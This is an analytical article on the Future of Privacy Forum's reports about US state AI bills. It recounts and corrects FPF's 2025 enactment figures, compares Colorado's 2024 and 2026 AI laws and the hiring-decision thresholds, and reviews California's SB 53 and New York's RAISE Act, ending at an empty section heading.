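# The Future of Privacy Forum's reports on US state AI legislation

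## What the Future of Privacy Forum publishes and how it counts state AI bills

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Since 2024 its staff have published reports on AI bills before US state legislatures. They sort the bills by subject, compare their wording and identify trends. In the 2025 edition they also reported that legislatures enacted 20 of 210 bills, or about 9 percent. That figure depends on which bills FPF chose to count and on its unusual definition of "enacted".

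### The organisation and its members

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008, and Jules Polonetsky is its chief executive. It has offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore. FPF says on its *About* page that its mission is to advance "principled and pragmatic" practices in data protection, AI and digital governance. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), it calls itself "membership-focused" and a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". It has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities.

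In a February 2025 statement attached to *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024), Polonetsky wrote that over 90 percent of FPF's funding came from the private sector. FPF also holds federal research grants, chiefly for work on privacy-enhancing technologies, but he wrote that no grant had paid for its work on state legislation. A recruiting leaflet, *FPF Membership* (2023), put the membership at more than 200 companies and foundations. FPF's price list, *Member Levels Benefits*, starts at $15,000 a year for start-ups and non-profits. A seat on the advisory board costs $35,000, and the top level, at $100,000 or more, includes consultations with FPF staff on a member's own products.

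Members who pay $35,000 or more also get detailed tracking of federal and state privacy legislation, which the 2023 leaflet said would focus on compliance. The public reports have the same focus, covering bills that a company might have to obey and leaving out most others. In an information sheet, the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) stated that it is not the policy voice of any group of companies and keeps complete control over its written reports, but it offers no outside check on these assurances.

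### Why the states, and how a bill becomes law

State legislatures lead on AI law in the United States largely because Congress has passed so few AI laws. In slides for a summit at the law firm FKKS, speakers from FPF and the International Association of Privacy Professionals counted dozens of AI bills in Congress and very few laws. The one notable exception they listed was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the same explanation for the states' activity. Members of Congress debated a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the White House has since tried to discourage such laws by executive order. *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, points out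 that an executive order cannot itself invalidate a state statute, though it may make legislators hesitate.

Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI legislation, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). The release comes from a technology trade association that would prefer a single national approach.

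A state bill begins when a legislator, called its sponsor, introduces it. A committee may amend the bill and decides whether to send it to the full chamber, and many bills fail at this stage. If the chamber passes the bill, it goes through much the same steps in the other chamber, except in Nebraska, which has only one. Once both chambers agree on one text, clerks prepare the final official copy, a step called enrolment. The governor can then sign or veto the bill. In most states, it also becomes law if the governor does nothing before a deadline. Legislators can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote.

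Comparing one year's count with the next is risky because state legislative sessions differ a good deal in length and timing. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that 46 legislatures meet in 2026, while Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only every other year. Four of the eleven laws that FPF listed as signed in 2025 came from Montana, Nevada and Texas, which have no regular session in 2026.

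Many of the bills divide duties between a developer, who builds an AI system, and a deployer, who uses it on or with people, though one company can be both. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants is a developer, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* assigns developers tasks such as gathering training data and choosing the model's design, and deployers tasks such as monitoring the system and dealing with the people it affects.

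### The publications

The series began with a four-page preview in July 2024. The full report, *U.S. State AI Legislation*, followed in September 2024 with a supplement on the individual bills. In its announcement, *FPF Unveils Report on Emerging Trends in U.S. State AI Regulation*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) explained that it had analysed "key bills" from 2023 and 2024 and had talked with state policymakers, civil society groups, businesses and technical experts. The report focused on AI in consequential decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as work, credit or health care. Colorado had just passed the first broad law of that kind. A selection of key bills can show how legislators borrow ideas from each other, but it can't be used to calculate a passage rate, because FPF chose the bills for their importance.

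The 2025 edition had the same parts. The Future of Privacy Forum published a preview, *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025), in July and the report itself, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), in October. Justine Gluck was a policy analyst at FPF, Beth Do a policy fellow and Tatiana Rice its senior director of US legislation. The main text is 17 pages long. A separate supplement by Gluck and colleagues has 18 tables and charts, with the status of the main bills and their definitions of terms such as "chatbot" and "frontier model". It contains most of what a reader needs to check the totals.

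In 2026 FPF turned to narrower publications. Gluck and Rafal Fryc compile FPF's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), a web page that they update as bills move. They count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year, and the table covers bills that have passed a first chamber, in the states or in Congress. Each row gives a bill's sponsor and status and marks which of about twenty kinds of provision the bill contains, such as age checks and limits on advertising. FPF has also published comparisons of single laws. It does not appear to have issued a 2026 edition of the annual report by early December.

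### How the 2025 count works

Gluck and colleagues start with bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies that develop or use AI. They exclude bills and resolutions that mention AI only in passing, along with changes to criminal statutes. They also exclude bills on elections, housing, agriculture, investment in workforce development and public education, reasoning that these less often put direct obligations on AI companies. They keep bills on government agencies' own use of AI if the requirements would probably reach the agencies' private suppliers. This leaves 210 bills in 42 states.

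FPF does not apply these rules entirely consistently. The report's introduction lists task-force bills among those excluded, yet task forces make up 7.5 percent of its chart of bill types. The exclusion of housing is also questionable. A bill covering only the software that landlords use to screen tenants would bind companies directly, and FPF had included housing in its 2024 list of consequential decisions.

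Other trackers count many more bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025. FPF says its count is lower because it looks only for bills likely to affect what companies must do. That explains most of the difference. In the supplement, Gluck and colleagues also divide NCSL's list by whether a bill puts obligations on industry. They find 295 bills that do and 685 that do not, which leaves 53 unexplained. In FPF's own list, about 160 bills put obligations on industry. So unless they judged the two lists by different standards, FPF's list is missing well over a hundred bills on NCSL's list that would bind companies. FPF's total is therefore a minimum for the number of state bills that would regulate AI companies, and probably well below the true number.

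The Future of Privacy Forum then sorts the 210 bills into 18 subcategories under four themes, with a separate group for bills too broad to fit any of them. The bill numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Theme | Subcategories | Share of bills with industry obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Use or context | Employment, health, finance, high-risk AI and automated decisions, data privacy | 41.9% (67 bills) |
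| Technology | Generative AI, frontier and foundation models, chatbots, biometrics | 29.4% (47 bills) |
| Liability and accountability | Liability, AI safety, transparency, sandboxes (supervised testing programmes) | 23.8% (38 bills) |
| Government use and strategy | Government use, task forces, regulatory agencies, investment | Left out of this breakdown |
| Miscellaneous | Comprehensive AI bills | 5.0% (8 bills) |

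The Future of Privacy Forum puts government use and strategy at roughly 30 percent of all bills, but also reports that only 50 of the 210 bills, or 23.8 percent, place no obligation on industry. Part of the mismatch may come from how the chart of subcategories counts bills. Its smallest slice, finance, is 0.4 percent, but a single bill out of 210 would be 0.5 percent. The slices fit a total of about 239, which suggests that some bills carry two labels and that the chart shows shares of labels rather than of bills. The 76.2 and 23.8 percent figures are safer for the split between bills that bind companies and bills that do not.

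Double labelling also inflates the passage rates by theme. Gluck and colleagues report that legislatures enacted 15 percent of the use-based bills, 24 percent of the technology bills and 26 percent of the liability bills. Applied to the numbers in the table, those rates would produce about 31 laws, but they count 20, because one law can appear under several themes once it has passed. Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, appears under all three. The rates therefore cannot show that liability bills were more likely to pass than others.

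### Recounting the twenty

Gluck and colleagues call a bill "enacted" once it has passed both chambers and been enrolled, even if the governor has yet to act. They explain this in an endnote, but in the body of the report they just put "(enacted)" after the bill's number. The Future of Privacy Forum's announcement, *The State of State AI* (2025), uses the more careful wording "enrolled or enacted". According to the supplement's list, only 11 of the 20 bills counted as enacted had become law. The other nine, eight from California and one from New York, were still awaiting a governor's decision.

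California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed three of the nine bills: AB 1064 on children's use of companion chatbots, SB 7 on automated decisions at work, and SB 11 on warnings about digital replicas. He signed the other five California bills. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, on the largest AI models, in December 2025. The total is therefore 17 laws. A reader who relies on the October report will wrongly believe that AB 1064 is in force in California.

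The division also uses inconsistent counts. The Forum's count of 20 laws excludes those solely about government use and those that only postpone an earlier law, but its count of 210 bills includes 50 that put no obligation on industry. A consistent rate for industry bills would divide by the remaining 160.

| Bills that passed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 through both chambers | 210 tracked by FPF | 9.5% |
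| 20 through both chambers | 160 with industry obligations | 12.5% |
| 11 on FPF's list of signed bills | 160 with industry obligations | 6.9% |
| 17 that became law | 160 with industry obligations | 10.6% |

The corrected rate, 10.6 percent, is close to the published one mostly by luck, because the vetoes lower the figure and the smaller denominator raises it. FPF's broad finding that about nine in ten of these bills failed still holds after the recount. Gluck and colleagues' claim in the introduction that most of the enacted bills concerned government use of AI or state investment does not hold up. Their own definition excludes laws solely about government use from the 20, and the supplement lists none of the 20 as an investment law.

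The July preview helps explain the slip. In it, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gave 22 enacted laws in a heading, but the text below gave 16 plus two awaiting signature, and listed those 18. Six of the 18, from Arkansas, Kentucky, Montana, New York and Texas, dealt with government's own use of AI. By October FPF had removed those six and added eight bills from California, bringing the total to 20. The sentence about government use probably describes the wider set of laws FPF was tracking before it narrowed the list. Both documents gave the same total of 210 bills introduced.

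### The figures by party

Democrats sponsored 75.2 percent of the bills introduced, and Republicans sponsored 40.5 percent of those enacted, so Republican bills appear to have been much more likely to pass. This comparison holds only for FPF's wider set of laws, because Gluck and colleagues include government-use laws in the enacted total here, as they state in a note under the chart. The percentages are possible only if that total is at least 37 laws, nearly twice the headline figure of 20. If all of those laws came from the 210 bills FPF tracked, legislatures passed at least 17.6 percent of them.

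The Republican share is smaller among the 20 industry bills that passed. Republicans sponsored six and Democrats 13, while the last was part of New York's budget and has no named sponsor. Governors vetoed three of the Democratic bills, so Republicans sponsored six of the 17 that became law. Much of Republicans' apparent success thus came from laws about government's own use of AI. That was the subject of 43.4 percent of the bills they introduced, compared with 26.5 percent of Democrats' bills.

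The Republican share of enacted bills also depends on when it is measured. Gluck and colleagues note that it was closer to 75 percent before California's legislature finished its work. Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas, all with Republican majorities, had finished earlier in the year. The share fell to 41 percent once California's bills were included, so the figure on a given date mostly reflects which legislatures had acted by then.

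### What a count of bills measures

Counts like these can show where legislators put their effort, and a large enough change from one year to the next is hard to attribute to counting methods. Chatbots made up 3.8 percent of the labels in the 2025 chart, or about nine bills, and the 2026 tracker has nearly 126. The two products may define a chatbot bill differently, but no plausible difference in definition would account for a fourteenfold rise.

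The counts are a poor guide to how much law a state has made. Arkansas's HB 1876, which settles who owns AI-generated content, counts as one law, and so does California's SB 53 on frontier models. New York's budget bill also counts once, under chatbots, although it contains both rules on AI companions and a separate duty to disclose personalised algorithmic pricing. Colorado's postponement of its AI Act until June 2026 does not count at all because it only moved a date, although few votes that year mattered more to companies preparing to comply. The total of 20 also excludes regulations. The supplement lists California's draft privacy rules on automated decisions in the same table as the enacted bills, but they are not in the total because they came from an agency.

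## What the reports say about AI in hiring, lending and other consequential decisions

Most of FPF's *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) deals with bills on AI in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending. The report found that state legislators proposed this kind of bill more often than any other. It describes the bills' scope, their approach to algorithmic discrimination, the duties of developers and deployers, individual rights, and enforcement. Its main examples are the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), which became law in 2024, and AB 2930, a California proposal. In May 2026, before the Colorado act's start date, the state replaced it with a law built around disclosure.

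### Which decisions the bills cover

Most of the bills take their definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. That includes much ordinary software, so a bill's scope depends mainly on which decisions it covers and what role the software plays in them.

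Colorado's act covered decisions in eight areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, essential government services, health care, insurance and legal services. A decision counted if it had a "material, legal, or similarly significant effect" on whether a person got one of these, or on its cost or terms. Legislators borrowed much of that phrase from the European Union's data protection law. California's AB 2930 also covered utilities, adoption, voting and parts of criminal justice, and its definitions were more exact. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), California's definition of employment decisions lists pay, promotion, hiring, termination and some automated allocation of tasks, while Colorado's refers only to "employment or an employment opportunity".

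Many of the bills exempt everyday tools such as calculators and spam filters, and some exempt companies that already answer to another regulator, as Colorado did for insurers. Relief for small businesses was more contentious. Rice and colleagues report the objection that civil rights laws don't exempt them, which is only partly true because the main federal law on job discrimination applies only to employers with 15 or more workers.

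### How much of the decision AI must make

Legislators found it hardest to settle how large a part AI must play in a decision before a bill applies. Rice and colleagues set out three thresholds. The lowest is "facilitating" a decision, which California's privacy regulator used in early draft rules. The middle one is "substantial factor", a phrase that first appeared in Connecticut's SB 2. Colorado adopted it for AI output that assists in making a decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The highest is "controlling factor", which California's AB 331 (2023) and Virginia's HB 747 (2024) both used without defining it.

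Drafters quickly changed how much a tool must influence a decision to be covered. California's regulator switched to "substantially facilitate", which covers a tool only if its output is a key factor in a person's decision. AB 2930's threshold changed from "controlling factor" in February 2024 to "substantial factor" by July.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and chooses one person. The table shows how each threshold, and the test in Colorado's 2026 law, would apply to this process.

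| Test | What it requires | Is the ranking software covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | The software helps a person decide | Yes |
| Substantial factor | The output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Yes |
| Controlling factor | Undefined | Probably not |
| Materially influence (Colorado, 2026) | The output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome | Yes, if the recruiter uses the ranking |

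Under a "controlling factor" standard, the employer would argue that the recruiter controls the choice. An applicant ranked 250th could reply that the software alone kept anyone from reading her application. Virginia's bill would have made her case harder, because it covered only systems "specifically intended" to decide autonomously or to be a controlling factor. A vendor could avoid being covered by selling its software as an aid to recruiters.

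Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies only if a system's output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Software that ranks job applications meets both conditions if the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. If the software only summarised the applications, without scoring or ranking them, it would usually fall outside the law.

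*SB 189*, a chart Tatiana Rice made for FPF's members, compared the two Colorado laws while the second was still a bill. Rice concluded that the new threshold is higher, since the old one required only that the output could alter the decision. The change makes little difference for ranking software because the new test explicitly mentions ranking, but the chart omits those words and quotes only the test's first condition. The attorney general's draft rules may change the threshold again, as they propose detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

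### Why neither side accepts the middle threshold

Industry representatives told FPF that "facilitating" would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil rights groups said that "controlling factor" would let a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends. Rice and colleagues found that companies thought "substantial factor" unclear and civil society groups thought it too weak. Both complaints have some merit. An employer can't easily check beforehand whether an output is "capable of altering" a decision, because that depends on what might have happened without it. The employer is also the first to judge whether its own software qualifies.

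Civil rights groups argue that narrow thresholds let companies avoid regulation, and Rice and colleagues cite evidence from New York City in support. The city's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to post bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and to notify applicants. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

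The figures are consistent with that argument but don't prove it, because they don't show how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law. Some may have ignored the law, some may have decided that it did not apply to them, and others may have had no such tool. Rice and colleagues also cite the study for a sentence about "controlling factor", although their next footnote groups New York's wording with "substantial factor". If employers in New York did evade the law, the study is evidence against the middle threshold as well as the highest one.

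### A ban or a duty of care

Most of the bills define algorithmic discrimination as unlawful or unjustified differential treatment or impact that results from the use of AI and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. They differ on what a company must do to prevent it.

Rice and colleagues present AB 2930 as a blanket ban, which overstates the August 2024 version. Earlier versions had broadly barred deployers from using tools that resulted in discrimination. The August text barred companies from using or supplying a tool only if an impact assessment "identifies a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination", which gave companies a reason to make their assessments less thorough.

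Colorado instead required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's other requirements got a rebuttable presumption in its favour, meaning that a court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

If the software in the example unjustifiably ranked older applicants lower, a true ban could make the employer liable no matter how careful it had been. Under a duty of care, a court would ask whether the employer had tested and monitored the software as a reasonable employer would. Industry representatives favoured the duty of care, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

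Both models leave open how to treat disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than another. Under existing civil rights law, such a disparity is not automatically illegal. Courts also examine the practice itself, which an employer may be able to justify by the needs of the job. Rice and colleagues could not say how the new provisions would interact with that analysis. They noted in 2024 that federal regulators, among others, considered disparate impact a necessary part of any rule against discrimination by AI.

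The federal government has since taken nearly the opposite position. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's act, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the act would force developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics". In *xAI v. Weiser*, Gibson (2026) summarises the reasoning that some disparity between groups is inevitable, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until it disappears.

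The Justice Department also challenged the Colorado act's exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. FPF had described such exemptions as common in the bills and traced them to a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

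### Duties, rights and enforcement

Developers often cannot see how their customers, the deployers, use a system, and deployers often cannot see how it was built. Rice and colleagues explain that the bills therefore usually require developers to test their systems and document them for deployers, while deployers must notify the people affected and monitor results. Colorado also required deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out annual impact assessments. A deployer that substantially modified a system could take on a developer's duties too. This division of duties is harder to apply to open-source models because their users may be numerous and impossible to identify.

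An impact assessment records a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, while an audit measures its performance, usually to look for bias. Rice and colleagues warn that audits lack agreed methods. Critics of New York's law argued that the statistics it required might be unreliable and might diverge from the "four-fifths" rule already in use. Under that rule, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

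The two main bills gave individuals different ways to challenge a decision. Under AB 2930, an employer would have had to tell a job applicant in advance which of her characteristics the software would measure and how they would affect the decision. She could then have asked for an alternative process, such as having a person read her application. Colorado's act gave her fewer details in advance, but if she was rejected, the employer had to state the main reason and how far the AI had contributed. She could then correct wrong data and, if technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. The opt-out helps people who distrust the software from the start, while the appeal helps those who can see from the explanation that something went wrong.

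Most of the bills left enforcement to the state attorney general, though AB 2930 would also have given a role to California's Civil Rights Department. They commonly let a company avoid penalties by fixing a violation, within 45 days in the case of AB 2930. Colorado offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and followed a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Few legislators were willing to let individuals sue under the new laws. Consumer and civil rights groups considered such lawsuits essential to accountability, while industry advocates feared a surge in litigation. The bills generally preserved people's right to sue under existing discrimination law.

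### The turn to disclosure in 2025

Gluck and colleagues found that in 2025 no state followed Colorado in enacting a stand-alone law on high-risk AI. Nineteen bills of this kind never moved past introduction. Virginia's HB 2094 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad framework. The state's Senate passed a much reduced version that dealt mainly with transparency, but that did not become law either.

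Opponents said that broad laws would stifle innovation and copy the European Union's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that the resemblance was superficial and that bills like Virginia's were much narrower. More states borrowed Colorado's terms than its obligations. Gluck and colleagues found that the terms "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" had influenced laws in Utah and Montana, and that laws on government's own use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas had a similar structure.

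FPF's evidence for a turn to disclosure is weaker for hiring and lending. FPF counts eight enacted laws and regulations that require companies to tell people about AI, but three concern chatbots and two concern health care. Of the other three, California's SB 7, on decisions at work, was later vetoed, and New Jersey's privacy rules were still a draft. That leaves California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software whose output is used to make or guide decisions about people. FPF has better evidence for a retreat from impact assessments and other governance duties, because it could point to bills that dropped them in order to pass.

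Gluck and colleagues also doubt whether disclosure will work. They compare it to "notice and choice", the long-standing approach in privacy law where companies explain how they use people's data and people decide whether to accept it. Advocates have criticised that approach for putting the burden on consumers, and companies have complained that it can block harmless uses of data. Supporters of AI notices answer that people can't use their rights under civil rights or consumer law if they don't know that software was involved. FPF leaves the question open. In hiring, the value of a notice depends largely on whether it comes with other protections, because an applicant who learns that software will rank her, but has no alternative process or appeal, can only accept it or withdraw.

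### Colorado replaces its act

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations about its effect on innovation. Negotiations over changes failed in 2025, and legislators postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, whose proposals led to SB 26-189. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* gives 15 May 2026 as the date the bill was signed. The correct date is 14 May, according to both the Colorado General Assembly's official page for the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

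| Part of the law | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Company duties | Documentation, notices, risk management, impact assessments, reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Documentation, notices, records kept for three years |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Explanation, correction, human review if technically feasible | Explanation, correction, human review if commercially reasonable |
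| Enforcement | Attorney general; presumption of care and a defence for companies that cure violations | Attorney general; usually 60 days to cure a violation |

The new act also divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended, and generally neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The Future of Privacy Forum expects companies to have fewer duties but face less predictable lawsuits, because they can no longer cite a list of prescribed steps as evidence of reasonable care. In its view, large companies may prefer the certainty of detailed rules, while start-ups may rather risk lawsuits than pay for compliance in advance.

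FPF's comparison is a useful guide to the change, but parts of it do not match the signed text. FPF says both laws cover the same areas, but the new act no longer covers legal services. FPF also interprets the new act's employment coverage as limited to hiring. The relevant clause does refer to employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", but the act also protects employees and covers decisions on compensation, so it may well apply to pay and dismissal.

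The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the new act grants rights of explanation, correction and appeal only for adverse decisions, though Rice's chart shows that the 2024 act did the same. The larger loss is of information, since employers no longer have to describe the software's purpose before using it, and the new act does not expressly require them to give the main reason for a rejection.

Companies' duties under the new act begin on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the signed text also repeals the 2024 act on that date, which would leave the 2024 act in force for six months after its start date of 30 June. This would have little practical effect because of a court order. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law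 Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

xAI's lawsuit was still pending in early October, as reported by Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The company has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request the injunction, and that includes rules under a replacement law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published draft rules in August and accepted comments until 26 October. The attorney general has said that he will not enforce either law before the rules are final, StateScoop (2026) reported. There may be little left to argue about by then. The new act removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged, as the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out.

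Colorado's reversal supports FPF's 2025 finding that states were dropping governance duties from their laws in favour of disclosure, although SB 26-189's right to human review goes beyond disclosure. The reversal fits less well with the finding that states were choosing narrow laws for particular uses. SB 26-189 still covers seven areas, and it ends the 2024 act's partial exemption for employers with 50 or fewer staff.

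Colorado law still has most of the features that the 2024 report described, including the split between developers and deployers, rights after an adverse decision and enforcement by the attorney general. The report's discussion of discrimination is the most outdated part. FPF used three bills to compare a ban with a duty of care, but only Colorado's had been enacted, and that law no longer includes the duty of care. Requirements for impact assessments and risk management policies remain mainly in state privacy laws, where Gluck and colleagues had already found them in 2025.

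## What the reports say about frontier models, chatbots and liability

Bills on hiring and lending regulate a use of AI, regardless of which software a company chooses. Other bills cover particular technologies, chiefly chatbots and frontier models (very large general-purpose AI models), or who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. FPF's 2024 report has less than two pages on the technology bills. In the 2025 report, technology and liability take up more than half of the chapter on rules for companies.

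### California's SB 1047 in the 2024 report

Rice and colleagues discuss frontier models briefly at the end of the 2024 report. Their main example is SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. When they wrote, the legislature had passed the bill, but Governor Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign it. The bill would have required developers to certify to the state that their frontier models had a written "safety and security protocol" and that they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

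The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Rice and colleagues trace this threshold to President Biden's executive order on AI and compare it with the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. They wrongly treat the EU figure as part of the definition of a general-purpose model. It is actually the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk.

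Supporters of such thresholds argue that more complex models may be inherently more dangerous. Critics reply that computing power is a poor measure of risk, and that the approach targets speculative dangers while neglecting proven ones such as algorithmic bias. FPF cites only a Medium post and an opinion article in *Scientific American* for the critics' view. California's legislators later conceded part of the critics' argument. They wrote in the findings of a 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

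The other objection concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that faces duties and liability for a model may decide not to release it, and small companies, researchers and non-profits would then lose a tool they rely on. Late amendments to SB 1047 therefore excluded models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for a specific task) using less than $10 million of computing power. This protected the companies doing the fine-tuning more than the original developer, whose decision to release the model was the main concern.

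### Why FPF separates catastrophic risk from discrimination

Gluck and colleagues explain that frontier bills aim to prevent disasters, such as large security failures that injure people or damage critical infrastructure, while bills on high-risk AI deal with discrimination and harm to individuals. Frontier laws cover a model because of its size, even if no employer ever uses it. Colorado regulates a small program that ranks job applicants because of what it does, although it would never reach 10^26 operations. Most duties in frontier bills therefore fall on developers, and most duties in high-risk bills fall on deployers.

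Frontier and foundation models account for only 2.9 percent of the labels in FPF's 2025 chart, or about seven bills. That figure may be too low because the chart has a separate "AI safety" slice of 5.4 percent. Gluck and colleagues define this slice in the supplement as bills that require safety testing, published safety protocols or whistleblower protection. Several frontier bills fit that definition, and the two most important ones have both labels in the supplement. Together, the two slices cover at most about 20 bills.

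### From the veto to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Their June 2025 report's recommendations included whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations, and it advised matching any threshold to the purpose of the rule. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Under the resulting approach, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims.

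Gluck and colleagues compare SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both bills use the 10^26 threshold and require large developers to write and publish a safety plan. SB 53 also requires public transparency reports and protects employees who report serious risks. New York has since replaced the text FPF described, so the table shows both versions.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
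|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Financial test | Developer's revenue over $500 million | Model's computing cost over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Frontier AI framework | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
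| In force | 1 January 2026 | Replaced | 1 January 2027 |

The main text of the 2025 report is unclear about the role of California's revenue test. Under the definitions in FPF's supplement, any company that uses enough computing power to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Revenue only determines which of them are "large" and so have the heavier duties. The supplement, unlike the main text, also mentions that New York's 2025 version covered models made by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

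FPF is right that both bills dropped SB 1047's requirements for third-party audits and a full shutdown. Gluck and colleagues suggest that legislators wanted to avoid complex technical mandates that might hold back innovation. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a serious argument for that choice, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

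But FPF's explanation leaves out the lobbying. An analysis by Stanford Law School (2025) shows that SB 53 still had a section on independent audits in August 2025. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, other late amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' risk assessments of models for internal use confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to pressure from the technology industry.

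The report's section on frontier models also omits the requirement that developers report critical safety incidents, one of the main duties in both laws. It describes SB 53 as awaiting Newsom's signature, although he signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and FPF's report came out in October. FPF also mixes up the RAISE Act's bill numbers, so readers may struggle to find the bill. The Senate bill was S 6953 and the Assembly bill was A 6453.

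### The "strict liability" label

The supplement's list of enacted bills puts both SB 53 and the RAISE Act under "Strict Liability", but neither law imposes it. Strict liability makes a person or company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. California's penalty clause, available in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), allows only the attorney general to sue, and only when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The clause gives an injured person no new right to compensation.

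Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) shows that New York's 2025 text also relied on penalties that the attorney general could seek. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, lists the same four grounds as California's and expressly creates no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue under it. FPF may have meant that the attorney general need not prove carelessness. Even that reading does not fully fit SB 53, which excuses false statements if the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

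A New York bill in FPF's supplement, A 8833, would make developers "strictly liable" for injuries to people who were not using the model, regardless of how much care the developer took. A company that relied on FPF's strict liability label for SB 53 would wrongly think it faced the same exposure under that law.

### Frontier laws in late 2026

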